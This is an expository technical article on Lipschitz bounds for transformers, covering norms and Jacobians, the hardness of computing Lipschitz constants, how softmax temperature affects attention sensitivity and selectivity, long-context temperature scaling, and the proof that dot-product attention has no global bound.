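# Lipschitz Constraints and Temperature Scaling for Bounding Output Sensitivity in Transformers

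## What a Lipschitz bound says about a transformer

A Lipschitz bound is a number that limits how far a function's output can move when its input moves by a given distance. With a bound of 5, shifting any input by 0.1 in any direction shifts the output by at most 0.5. The condition is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903). According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026), he first wrote down a general form of it in an 1864 study of Fourier series, and later used it to establish when a differential equation has exactly one solution. Machine learning researchers apply it to neural networks, where the input is an image or text in numerical form and the output is a set of scores for the possible answers. The transformer, the architecture behind current large language models and many vision systems, is a difficult case because its central operation has no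 Lipschitz bound on unrestricted inputs.

Interest in these bounds grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to see or hear the difference, but enough to change the network's answer. According to Brau and colleagues, Battista Biggio and others showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks at test time, and Christian Szegedy and others independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. As a first explanation, Szegedy's group bounded how much each successive operation in the network could amplify a disturbance, and found that the bounds were very large. Over the next decade, many defences worked against known attacks but failed against stronger or better-tuned ones. Lipschitz bounds are appealing because they cover every perturbation up to a given size, including those no attacker has tried.

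### The bound, the constant and the choice of norm

For a function $f$ from vectors to vectors, the Lipschitz condition is

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y,$$

where the bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the length of a vector. Any $L$ that satisfies the inequality is a Lipschitz bound, and the smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. The function $3x$ has the constant 3, but 3.1 and 300 are valid bounds for it too. What researchers compute for a real network is nearly always a bound, and it may lie far above the constant. Such a bound is still true. It just rules out very little.

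Some functions have no Lipschitz constant. The slope of $x^2$ is $2x$, which grows without limit, so no single $L$ works for every pair of inputs. On the interval from −10 to 10, though, the constant is 20, and on the interval from −1 to 1 it is 2. A bound is called global if it holds for all inputs and local if it holds only near a given input or on a bounded set. The distinction matters for transformers because attention, like $x^2$, has local bounds but no global one.

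A Lipschitz constant also depends on the norms used to measure changes. Take the matrix with the single row $(3\;\;4)$, which turns an input $(x_1,x_2)$ into $3x_1+4x_2$. If the change to the input has Euclidean length 1, the output can move by up to 5, for the change $(0.6,\,0.8)$. If each coordinate can change by up to 1, the output can move by up to 7. If the two absolute changes add up to at most 1, the output can move by up to 4, for the change $(0,\,1)$. A Lipschitz constant is therefore hard to interpret unless its norms are stated. Converting a bound from one norm to another can loosen it by a large factor in high dimensions. For example, a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 numbers, and changing each by $\varepsilon$ gives a change of Euclidean length about $388\,\varepsilon$. Norms below are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

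### Jacobians, spectral norms and two rules

The Jacobian of a function at a point is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. For very small changes the function acts like this matrix, and the norm of the matrix is the most it can stretch a vector. The Lipschitz constant is the largest stretch found anywhere, or more exactly the supremum:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_x \|J_f(x)\|.$$

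Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the equality needs a convex domain. The proof adds up small changes along the straight line from $x$ to $y$, so that line has to stay inside the domain.

Many networks use the activation function ReLU, $\max(0,x)$, which has no derivative at zero. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved a version of the formula that covers such functions, for any pair of norms, using a generalized Jacobian built from the derivatives at nearby smooth points. They also warn that software can return the wrong derivative. For example, $2x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0 and therefore returns a slope of 2 there. Almost every choice of weights avoids this problem.

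The Jacobian of a linear layer $Wx+b$ is $W$ at every input, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of $W$, its largest singular value. Power iteration estimates this value with little computation. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $W^\top W$ and rescales it, which turns the vector towards the direction that $W$ stretches most.

Two rules extend these facts to whole networks. When one function feeds into another, their bounds multiply, $\mathrm{Lip}(g\circ f)\le \mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, because the second function can amplify a change that the first has already amplified. When a network adds the outputs of two functions, their bounds add, $\mathrm{Lip}(f+g)\le \mathrm{Lip}(f)+\mathrm{Lip}(g)$.

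A two-layer example shows both how to use the multiplication rule and how it loses accuracy. Let $f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$ with

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has spectral norm 4 and ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, so the product rule gives the bound $4\times1\times4=16$. The true constant is 4, because the first layer stretches only one coordinate and the second stretches only the other. For example, if the input moves from $(1,1)$ to $(1.1,1)$, the first layer's output moves from $(4,1)$ to $(4.4,1)$, and the second's from $(4,4)$ to $(4.4,4)$. The final output moves by 0.4, four times the change in the input, while the bound allows 1.6. For ten copies of this network in sequence, the product rule's bound is too large by a factor of $4^{10}$, more than a million.

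### How far computed bounds lie from the constant

Trained networks show the same effect. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) trained ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer on two-dimensional inputs, so that a fine grid search could closely approximate the true Lipschitz constant. They compared this value with the product of spectral norms and with SeqLip, their own method, which accounts for misalignment between the directions that neighbouring layers stretch most.

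| Layers | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Grid search (close to the true constant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 21.47 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.87 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product of the per-layer bounds overestimates the network's true Lipschitz constant about fivefold at four layers and more than a thousandfold at ten, while the true constant hardly grows. For AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier, the product came to about 36 million, and nobody knew how much of that was overestimate.

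Computing the constant exactly, which would remove the doubt, is not feasible in general. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within each piece, every hidden neuron is either on or off, and the Jacobian of a two-layer network is $W_2DW_1$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Finding the constant means finding the worst on-off pattern, and 30 hidden neurons already allow up to about a billion patterns. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard for two layers, so unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the result to every $p$-norm, which covers all three ways of measuring length in the example above. It also contains a proof, under a standard complexity assumption,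 that the exponent in the running time must grow roughly in proportion to the number of inputs.

Even approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard in the worst case. For three-layer networks, it is NP-hard to get within a fixed multiplicative factor, according to the summary of existing theory in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026). This is because it is hard to decide whether a two-layer network ever gives a positive output. Applying a ReLU to that network's output gives a function that is zero everywhere exactly when the answer is no. Its Lipschitz constant is then zero, and any multiplicative approximation would distinguish zero from a positive value, which would answer the original question.

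The Euclidean Lipschitz constant is hard to compute even for networks with non-negative weights after the first layer, which compute convex functions whose minimum can be found in polynomial time. Das and colleagues proved that this holds even when the input has few dimensions, and Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) independently reached the same conclusion in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*.

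These theorems concern the worst case over arbitrary weights. It is still possible to compute a valid upper bound, or to build a network from layers whose constants are known in advance. For very small networks, even the exact constant can be computed. Jordan and Dimakis computed the local constant, for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, of a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. This took about 69 seconds on average. The product of layer norms was 213% too high, and a faster local method was 63% too high. The largest gradient over a random selection of test points was 42% too low, which is a more dangerous error because an underestimate is not a valid upper bound.

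### The parts of a transformer

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017. It works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and usually image patches in vision. The first layer replaces each token with a vector, so a sequence of $N$ tokens becomes a matrix $X$ with $N$ rows.

Attention is the step that mixes information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of every query with every key; these products are the attention scores, and a high score means that the two vectors are long or point in similar directions. The softmax function exponentiates the scores in each row and divides by their sum, which yields positive attention weights that add up to 1. The new vector for a token is the average of all the value vectors under those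 weights. In matrix form,

$$\mathrm{Attention}(X)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V,\qquad Q=XW_Q,\quad K=XW_K,\quad V=XW_V,$$

where $d$ is the width of the query and key vectors. The divisor $\sqrt d$ is the standard attention temperature. If a sequence has two tokens and the scores of one query, after division, are 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. A transformer runs several such heads in parallel, joins their outputs and multiplies the result by one more matrix.

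A feed-forward layer follows attention and applies a linear map, an activation function such as GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and a second linear map to each token separately. Normalization keeps the numbers in a steady range, typically by subtracting the mean of a token's entries and dividing by their standard deviation. A residual connection around each part adds the part's input $x$ to its output $\phi(x)$, giving $x+\phi(x)$. Large models stack dozens of these blocks. A last linear map produces the logits, one score for each class or possible next token, and a final softmax turns them into probabilities.

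The bounds for most of these pieces follow directly from the tools above. Luo and colleagues give the constants for the activation functions and softmax, and correct earlier papers' softmax value of 1.

| Part | Lipschitz constant or bound (Euclidean) |
|---|---|
| Linear map $W$ | spectral norm of $W$ |
| ReLU | 1 |
| GELU | about 1.13 |
| Softmax, from scores to weights | 1/2 |
| Residual connection around a part with bound $L$ | $1+L$ |
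| Layer normalization | no finite bound in its textbook form |
| Dot-product attention | none globally; finite on any bounded set of inputs |

The feed-forward layer is easy to bound, even for long sequences. It applies the same function to each token separately, so its Lipschitz constant on the whole matrix $X$ is no larger than on a single row. Layer normalization is harder to bound because it divides by the standard deviation of each token's vector. When the vector's entries are almost equal, the divisor is almost zero and tiny differences grow enormously. Implementations add a small constant to the variance, which makes the bound finite but possibly very large.

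Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, but attention also multiplies input-dependent quantities together, first to compute the scores and again when it applies the softmax weights to the values. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that attention therefore has no global Lipschitz bound in any $p$-norm, although it has a finite bound on any closed and bounded set of inputs. Multiplying the layers' constants gives no finite bound if even one layer is unbounded, so a global bound for a transformer requires changing attention, limiting its inputs, or both.

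### Insensitive, robust and provably robust

A network with a small Lipschitz constant is insensitive, meaning that its logits move little when its input moves little. A classifier is robust at an input if no perturbation below a stated size changes the predicted class. A small Lipschitz constant alone does not make a classifier robust. Dividing all of a network's logits by 1,000 also divides its Lipschitz constant by 1,000, but the highest logit remains the highest at every input, so every attack that worked before still works. The Lipschitz bound matters for robustness only relative to the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, and the division shrinks both by the same factor.

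Provable robustness also requires a calculation on the finished model showing that the prediction cannot change. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being provably robust are logically independent. A network trained on heavily varied data may be very hard to fool but offer no means of proving it. Proof is trivial for a linear classifier because the distance to the decision boundary has a simple formula, but if the classifier's margins are small, the proofs cover only minute perturbations. A loose Lipschitz bound can also limit the proofs to minute perturbations, even when the network is in fact robust to much larger ones.

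Even a tight proof shows only that the output is stable. If the network is confidently wrong about an image, the proof guarantees that it is also wrong about every nearby image. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a guarantee of at least a stated size.

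## Softmax temperature and the sensitivity of attention weights

A designer can divide the attention scores by a positive number $T$ other than the standard temperature $\sqrt d$. Raising the temperature shrinks the differences between scores and spreads the weights more evenly over the keys, while lowering it concentrates the weight on the key with the top score. Some papers use the inverse temperature $\beta=1/T$, which multiplies the scores. The temperature setting that chatbot users can change divides the final logits rather than the attention scores.

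### The Jacobian and the bound 1/(2T)

Suppose one query has scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ before the division. Its attention weights are

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}}.$$

The quotient rule gives the partial derivatives. A key's weight rises with its own score at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)/T$, and falls with another key's score at the rate $p_ip_j/T$. In matrix form,

$$J=\frac1T\left(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\right),$$

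where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every row of $J$ sums to zero, because adding the same number to all the scores changes no weight.

To bound the norm of $J$, add up the absolute values in row $i$. The other keys' weights sum to $1-p_i$, so the total is

$$\frac1T\Big(p_i(1-p_i)+p_i\sum_{j\ne i}p_j\Big)=\frac{2p_i(1-p_i)}{T}\le\frac1{2T},$$

since $p(1-p)$ is never more than 1/4. The spectral norm of a symmetric matrix cannot exceed its largest absolute row sum. To see why, take an eigenvector $v$ whose eigenvalue $\mu$ has the largest size, and let $v_i$ be its largest entry in absolute value. Then $|\mu|\,|v_i|=|\sum_j J_{ij}v_j|\le |v_i|\sum_j|J_{ij}|$. So the softmax has the Lipschitz bound $1/(2T)$ from scores to weights, and doubling the temperature halves it. The bound covers this step only. How far the scores move when the input moves is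 a separate question.

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the same bound holds in every $\ell_p$ norm. If the size of a change is its largest absolute coordinate ($p=\infty$), the norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. If the size is the sum of the absolute coordinates ($p=1$), the norm is the largest column sum of absolute values, which is the same number for a symmetric matrix. An interpolation inequality extends the bound to all the norms in between, including the Euclidean norm. Nair lists nine earlier works that used 1 at $T=1$, which is valid but twice as large as necessary, and one that used 1/4, which is too small to be a valid bound.

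For $p=1$ and $p=\infty$, softmax attains the bound of 1/2 whenever one key has a weight of exactly one half. For the norms in between, softmax over two keys attains it when their scores are equal. With three or more keys it only comes arbitrarily close, because attaining the bound would require two weights of one half and all the others exactly zero, and an exponential is never zero. With ten keys, two at score 0 and eight at −20, Nair found a change of length 0.0001 in the scores that moved the weights 0.49999995 times as far.

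Trained models also get close to the limit. Nair took attention scores from language models reading short prompts, shifted them slightly at random and recorded the largest ratio of output change to input change. On one set of 100 prompts, the largest ratio was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B. Near-ties between two dominant keys therefore occur in practice, and no smaller constant would be safe.

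### Where a higher temperature raises sensitivity

With two keys, the weights depend only on the gap $g$ between the scores. The leading key's weight and its slope are

$$p=\frac1{1+e^{-g/T}},\qquad \frac{dp}{dg}=\frac{p(1-p)}T.$$

At equal scores the slope is $1/(4T)$, which is consistent with a norm of $1/(2T)$ because the norm compares whole vectors. The shortest way to create a gap of $\delta$ is to move the two scores by $\delta/2$ in opposite directions, a Euclidean distance of $\delta/\sqrt2$. For small $\delta$, each weight then moves by about $\delta/(4T)$, so the weight vector moves by about $\sqrt2\,\delta/(4T)$. Dividing this by the distance the scores moved gives $1/(2T)$.

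If two scores start out equal, widening the gap between them by 0.4 raises the larger weight from 0.5 to about 0.599 at $T=1$, but only to about 0.525 at $T=4$. In this case, the higher temperature cuts the increase from about 0.099 to about 0.025.

Now suppose the gap is 4. At $T=1$ the leading key has 98% of the weight and the slope is about 0.018. At $T=4$ it has 73% and the slope is about 0.049, nearly three times as steep.

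| Temperature | Slope at gap 0 | Slope at gap 4 | Leading weight at gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0007 | 0.9997 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.052 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.049 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.56 |

The cause is saturation. At $T=1$, a gap of 4 lies on the flat part of the softmax curve, where the leading key has nearly all the weight and small changes in the scores hardly matter. Setting $T=4$ divides the gap by 4, which moves it back to the steep part. For a gap of 4, the slope is greatest at a temperature of about 2.6 and stays above its $T=1$ value until $T$ reaches about 14, where the leading key has only 57% of the weight and attention is barely selective.

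Slopes describe only small changes. A perturbation that closes the gap entirely moves the weight by 0.48 at $T=1$ and by 0.23 at $T=4$, so the higher temperature reduces sensitivity to large perturbations even here. The weight changes at the two temperatures are equal when the gap shrinks by a little over 2.

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, extended the local picture to any number of keys. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the largest and second-largest weights, then

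$$\|J\|\le\frac{p_1(1-p_1+p_2)}{T}.$$

The right-hand side is zero when one key has all the weight and $1/(nT)$ when $n$ keys share the weight equally. It reaches its maximum, $1/(2T)$, only when two keys have half the weight each. A head is therefore least sensitive when it puts nearly all its weight on one key or spreads it thinly over many, and most sensitive when it splits its weight evenly between two. On the attention weights of a large vision transformer, the right-hand side exceeded the true norm by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for the simpler bound $2p_1(1-p_1)$.

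Raising the softmax temperature of a trained model lowers the maximum sensitivity of its attention weights over all possible scores, which is what a global guarantee uses. But on an input where a head already puts nearly all its weight on one key, the same change can make those weights more sensitive.

### How training can undo a fixed temperature

The score for a query from token $x_i$ and a key from token $x_j$, after division, is

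$$\frac{x_iW_QW_K^\top x_j^\top}{T}.$$

If an engineer raises $T$ from 1 to 4 and training then doubles every entry of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the query-key products become four times as large, which cancels the change in $T$. The layer computes the same function as before, so it is just as sensitive to its input. The softmax bound falls from 1/2 to 1/8, but the map from the input to the scores before division by $T$ becomes four times as steep.

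The same cancellation appears in bounds on the whole attention step. In the one that Yudin and colleagues derived, the weights and the temperature enter together, as the norm of $W_QW_K^\top/\sqrt d$. Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, proved a related statement about the attention weights themselves. If the product of query length and key length is at most $\Delta$, each of $n$ weights satisfies

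$$\frac1n e^{-2\Delta/T}\le p_i\le\frac1n e^{2\Delta/T}.$$

Only the ratio $\Delta/T$ appears here, so a head whose queries and keys have large norms can be just as selective at a high temperature as one whose queries and keys have small norms at a low temperature.

A fixed temperature thus limits sensitivity only if something also limits the norms of the queries and keys. A designer can cap the norms of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, or rescale every query and key to length 1, which keeps the scores between −1 and 1. Changing $T$ after training prevents the weights from adjusting to offset the change, but the model then runs with attention patterns it did not learn to use.

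### The price in selectivity

Once the scores have a limited range, the temperature also limits how strongly a head can pick out one key. Suppose that one of $n$ keys has a score $g$ above its rivals, which all score the same. Its weight is

$$p=\frac1{1+(n-1)e^{-g/T}}.$$

For this to equal 0.9, the rivals' combined term $(n-1)e^{-g/T}$ must be 1/9, so

$$g=T\ln\big(9(n-1)\big).$$

With 1,000 keys and $T=1$, the gap has to be about 9.1 for one key to receive a weight of 0.9. If the temperature doubles and the gap stays the same, that weight drops to about 0.09, because the key now has only 95 times the weight of each of the other 999 keys, down from 8,991 times. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) gives a more general version of the calculation for several important keys and any target weight, and the required gap also grows with $\log n$ there.

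If the scores can only lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible gap is 2. The temperature can then be at most $2/\ln(9(n-1))$, and the softmax bound is at least

$$\frac1{2T}\ge\frac{\ln(9(n-1))}4.$$

| Number of keys | Gap needed at $T=1$ | Highest $T$ for scores in [−1, 1] | Softmax bound at that $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.46 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 0.22 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 13.7 | 0.15 | 3.4 |
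| 1,000,000 | 16.0 | 0.12 | 4.0 |

Keeping $T=1$ with unit-length queries and keys would give a bound of 0.5, but the best-matching of 1,000 keys could then get at most about 0.7% of the weight, so the head could do little more than average the values.

Attention weights can come close to the larger bound. With 1,000 keys and $T=0.22$, the sensitivity is about 2.2, against a limit of 2.3, when two keys tie with scores of 1 and all the others score −1. It falls to about 0.4 when a single key leads with a weight of 0.9. A head that can concentrate its weight on one key is therefore quite stable once it does so, and is most sensitive when two keys tie for the highest score.

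A different normalizing function can avoid the dependence on $n$. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* proves that $\alpha$-entmax, a relative of softmax that can assign weights of exactly zero, keeps a constant weight on a fixed number of high-scoring keys no matter how many low-scoring keys are added, provided the gap is large enough. Softmax at a fixed temperature and gap cannot do this, because each extra key adds a positive term to the denominator.

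### Measurements on GPT-2

Mudarisov and colleagues measured how temperature changes the sensitivity of attention weights in a trained language model. They gave chapters of *War and Peace* to the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. For each head, they extracted the attention scores and added a random vector of length $\varepsilon$. They computed the softmax before and after this change and divided the distance between the two sets of weights by $\varepsilon$. They averaged the result over the tokens in each head and reported the highest average among the heads, for a range of temperatures and for $\varepsilon$ equal to 0.001, 0.1 and 10.

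Below $T=0.1$, the sensitivity followed the $1/T$ trend that the theory predicts. From $T=1$ upwards, it was about two orders of magnitude lower. Smaller perturbations gave higher values, partly because two sets of attention weights can never be more than $\sqrt2$ apart. The sensitivity to a perturbation of length 10 therefore cannot exceed about 0.14 at any temperature.

The experiment is better evidence for the trend than for any particular number. With hundreds of keys, a random direction is usually far from the one that changes the weights most, and averaging over tokens hides the few near-ties where sensitivity peaks. Nair took the maximum over tokens instead and found values just under 0.5 in GPT-2 at its ordinary temperature. The theoretical upper bound that Mudarisov and colleagues plotted, the smaller of $1/(4T)$ and $\sqrt2$, is also too low. With two tied keys, sensitivity reaches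 $1/(2T)$, which is 0.5 at $T=1$, where their bound is 0.25, and 5 at $T=0.1$, where their bound is about 1.4. In the paper's notation, $T$ divides the raw products of queries and keys, so the usual value for GPT-2's 64-wide heads is 8. If the experiment followed that notation, temperatures below 0.1 are far below the model's usual setting.

Mudarisov and colleagues also report that the heads lost selectivity at temperatures of 1 and above, but they give no figure for the loss. They measured selectivity in a separate experiment, without varying the temperature. They selected the $N$ tokens with the highest weights, scaled each token's vector by its weight, and checked whether it lay closer to the weighted sum than every scaled vector outside the selection. The share of selected tokens that passed this test fell until $N$ was about 16, then levelled off between 70% and 85%. The GPT-2 results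 therefore show only the fall in sensitivity, and the size of the loss in selectivity that accompanies it has to be estimated from calculations like the one for 1,000 keys.

### Longer contexts push the temperature down

Developers of language models mostly want to lower the temperature instead. As a text gets longer, each query faces more keys, and at a fixed temperature a key with a bounded score advantage receives less and less weight. In *SoftMax Is Not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković et al. (2025) proved that softmax cannot stay sharp as the problem grows, and proposed adjusting the temperature while the model runs, based on how spread out the attention weights are. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) traces retrieval failures in collections of up to a million tokens to this dilution of attention, and the remedies it tests include length-dependent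 scores.

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) proposes multiplying the attention scores by $s\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of keys and $s$ is learned separately for each head. If one key scores $g$ higher than the others, which are all tied, its weight is $e^{sg\ln n}=n^{sg}$ times each of theirs. When $sg$ is greater than 1, this ratio grows faster than the number of other keys, so the key keeps its weight at any length, but when $sg$ is less than 1, its weight falls toward zero as $n$ grows. Language models with this change learned faster in pretraining. The change is equivalent to setting the temperature to $T=1/(s\ln n)$, so the softmax bound becomes $(s\ln n)/2$ and grows with the length of the text.

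Theory supports a rate of this kind, at least in simple models. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, studied a simplified transformer and found a sharp transition when the inverse temperature grows like $\log n$. If it grows more slowly, attention averages the tokens until they all point in one direction, and if it grows faster, each token attends only to itself and the layer stops mixing information. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) reports that, at the transition and for a random context, attention settles on a bounded number of tokens that still depend on the content.

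The temperature can depend on more than length. Selective Attention, a 2024 method that *TabICLv2* (2026) reviews, uses a small network to compute a temperature from each query. To preserve the top keys' share of the attention weight during long generations, *SharpDraft* (2026) applies length-dependent scaling to a small draft model that proposes tokens for a larger model to check.

Published rules disagree about how fast the inverse temperature should grow. Some analyses suggest $(\log n)^{1/2}$, Nakanishi's method and the Qwen models use $\log n$, and YaRN, a widely used technique for extending a model's context, amounts to $(\log n)^2$. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, traced the disagreement to different assumptions about the scores. For each query they count the keys whose score is within a distance $t$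 of the highest, including the top key itself, and call this number $N(t)$. Their critical inverse temperature is

$$\Lambda=\max_{t>0}\frac{\ln N(t)}t.$$

For example, suppose a query has 1,000 keys, with nine scoring 1 below the top key and the other 990 scoring 10 below it. The top key and the nine close ones give $\ln(10)/1\approx2.3$, while the full set gives $\ln(1000)/10\approx0.7$. The nine close keys therefore determine the scale, and the 990 distant ones hardly matter. Hayase and Karakida proved that, as the context lengthens, the difference between the two largest weights vanishes if the inverse temperature grows more slowly than $\Lambda$, and one key ends up with all the weight if it grows faster. Different patterns of scores give different growth rates for $\Lambda$, so no single scaling rule suits every model.

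Hayase and Karakida tested this on Qwen-7B-Chat, which was trained on contexts of 8,192 tokens, by multiplying its attention scores by $(\log n/\log 8192)^\xi$ and varying the exponent $\xi$. On both books and mathematical papers, the model predicted text best with $\xi$ at 2.5 for contexts of 16,384 tokens and at 2 for 32,768 tokens. Estimates of the exponent from the attention scores alone were about 2.3 and 1.75, although these used only nine documents. They also trained a 124-million-parameter model with a separate learned inverse temperature for each position up to 1,024. The best-fitting exponent for that model was only 0.4 to 0.5, but the learned temperature still fell as the context grew.

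The increase in sensitivity is modest at these lengths. The best exponents for Qwen correspond to multiplying the scores by about 1.20 at 16,384 tokens and 1.33 at 32,768, which raises the softmax bound by the same factors. The extra sensitivity does not always make attention more selective. In about 3% to 9% of the attention rows that Hayase and Karakida examined, two or more keys tied exactly for the top score. They excluded these rows because no temperature can separate tied keys. If two tied keys hold nearly all the weight, the sensitivity is close to $1/(2T)$, so lowering the temperature makes the weights easier to disturb without favoring either key.

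## Why standard attention has no global bound

The softmax bound does not carry over to attention as a whole, because the scores are themselves products of two functions of the input. With the query from token $x_i$ and the key from token $x_j$, the score is

$$s_{ij}=x_iAx_j^\top,\qquad A=\frac{W_QW_K^\top}{\sqrt d}.$$

If $x_i$ moves by a small vector $\delta$, the score moves by $\delta Ax_j^\top$, which grows in proportion to the length of $x_j$, so a small movement can change the score a great deal when $x_j$ is long. After softmax, the weights change by up to half as much as the scores. The weights then multiply the value vectors, which are also long when the tokens are long. Because the lengths of the other tokens affect both the scores and the value vectors, doubling them can make the output four times as sensitive.

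### The proof for one-dimensional tokens

Kim and colleagues give the proof first for tokens that are single numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The matrix $A$ is then a number $a$, which must not be zero, and the value matrix can be set to 1. The output for token $i$ is

$$f_i=\sum_j p_{ij}x_j,\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{e^{a x_ix_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_ix_k}}.$$

One unbounded entry of the Jacobian is enough to rule out a global bound, because every $p$-norm of a matrix is at least as large as each of its entries. The relevant entry is the derivative of $f_i$ with respect to its own token $x_i$.

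That token affects $f_i$ in three ways. It is one of the values in the average, which contributes $p_{ii}$ to the derivative. It is the query in every score, so the score for token $j$ changes at the rate $ax_j$. It is also the key in its own score, $ax_i^2$, which adds another $ax_i$ to that score's rate.

By the softmax derivative, if the scores change at rates $r_j$, the weights change at rates $p_{ij}\big(r_j-\sum_k p_{ik}r_k\big)$. Setting $r_j=ax_j$, multiplying by the values $x_j$ and adding up gives

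$$a\Big(\sum_j p_{ij}x_j^2-\Big(\sum_j p_{ij}x_j\Big)^2\Big)=a\,\mathrm{Var}_i,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_i$ is the variance of a token picked at random with the attention weights as probabilities. The whole derivative is

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\,\mathrm{Var}_i+a\,p_{ii}x_i(x_i-f_i)+p_{ii}.$$

Now let $x_i=0$. Every score of token $i$ is then zero, so every weight is $1/n$, whatever the other tokens are. The middle term vanishes, the last equals $1/n$, and the first is $a$ times the ordinary variance of all $n$ tokens, including the one at zero. The other tokens can be arbitrarily far apart, so the derivative is unbounded and no global Lipschitz bound exists.

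### Tokens at 0, R and −R

For three tokens at 0, $R$ and $-R$, with $a=1$, the mean is 0 and the variance is $2R^2/3$, so the derivative at the zero token is $(1+2R^2)/3$. This is 67 for $R=10$ and 6,667 for $R=100$.

With $R=10$, moving the zero token to 0.01 changes its scores for the other two tokens from 0 to 0.1 and −0.1, and its output from 0 to about 0.67. With $R=100$, the same shift changes the scores to 1 and −1, and the output to about 57.5.

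The steep region is narrow, but a global bound still has to cover it. An attention output is an average, so here it always stays between $-R$ and $R$, and a slope in the thousands cannot continue for long. If the token moves to 0.1 with $R=100$, its scores become 10 and −10, the token at 100 takes nearly all the weight, and the derivative drops to about 0.46. Kim and colleagues attribute the slope to how fast softmax saturates, which increases as the other tokens spread out.

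Raising the attention temperature does not produce a global bound. Dividing the scores by a further factor of 100 brings the derivative at $R=100$ back down to 67, but at $R=1{,}000$ it is 6,667 again.

The argument carries over to real attention layers. When tokens have many coordinates, a covariance matrix replaces the variance, and its diagonal entries grow in the same way. Adding learned biases to the queries and keys does not generally give a bound, because if the query matrix has full rank, some token exactly cancels the query bias and again spreads its attention evenly. When Kim and colleagues searched numerically for inputs with a large Jacobian norm, the norm diverged.

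Methods that need a Lipschitz bound on all inputs therefore cannot use standard attention. An example is the invertible residual network, which recovers $x$ from $x+f(x)$ and relies on $f$ having a Lipschitz constant below 1. Kim and colleagues also expect unstable training when some tokens are close to zero and others are large.

### Tokens inside a ball

Attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant if every token vector has norm at most $R$, because its derivative is continuous. This condition is realistic because transformers keep token vectors bounded by normalizing them before or after each attention layer. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa et al., 2025) adds that a model's input vectors are bounded anyway, since its vocabulary is finite.

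Kim and colleagues are more cautious about this approach. A finite constant can still be very large, so knowing only that it exists does not help. Each attention layer also receives inputs from a different bounded set, which depends on the weights of the layers before it. Passing every layer's inputs through a sigmoid would give all layers the same input range, but gradients vanish where the sigmoid is flat.

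Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how large the constant can be. For one head and $n$ tokens of length at most $R$, they proved

$$\mathrm{Lip}\le\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}.$$

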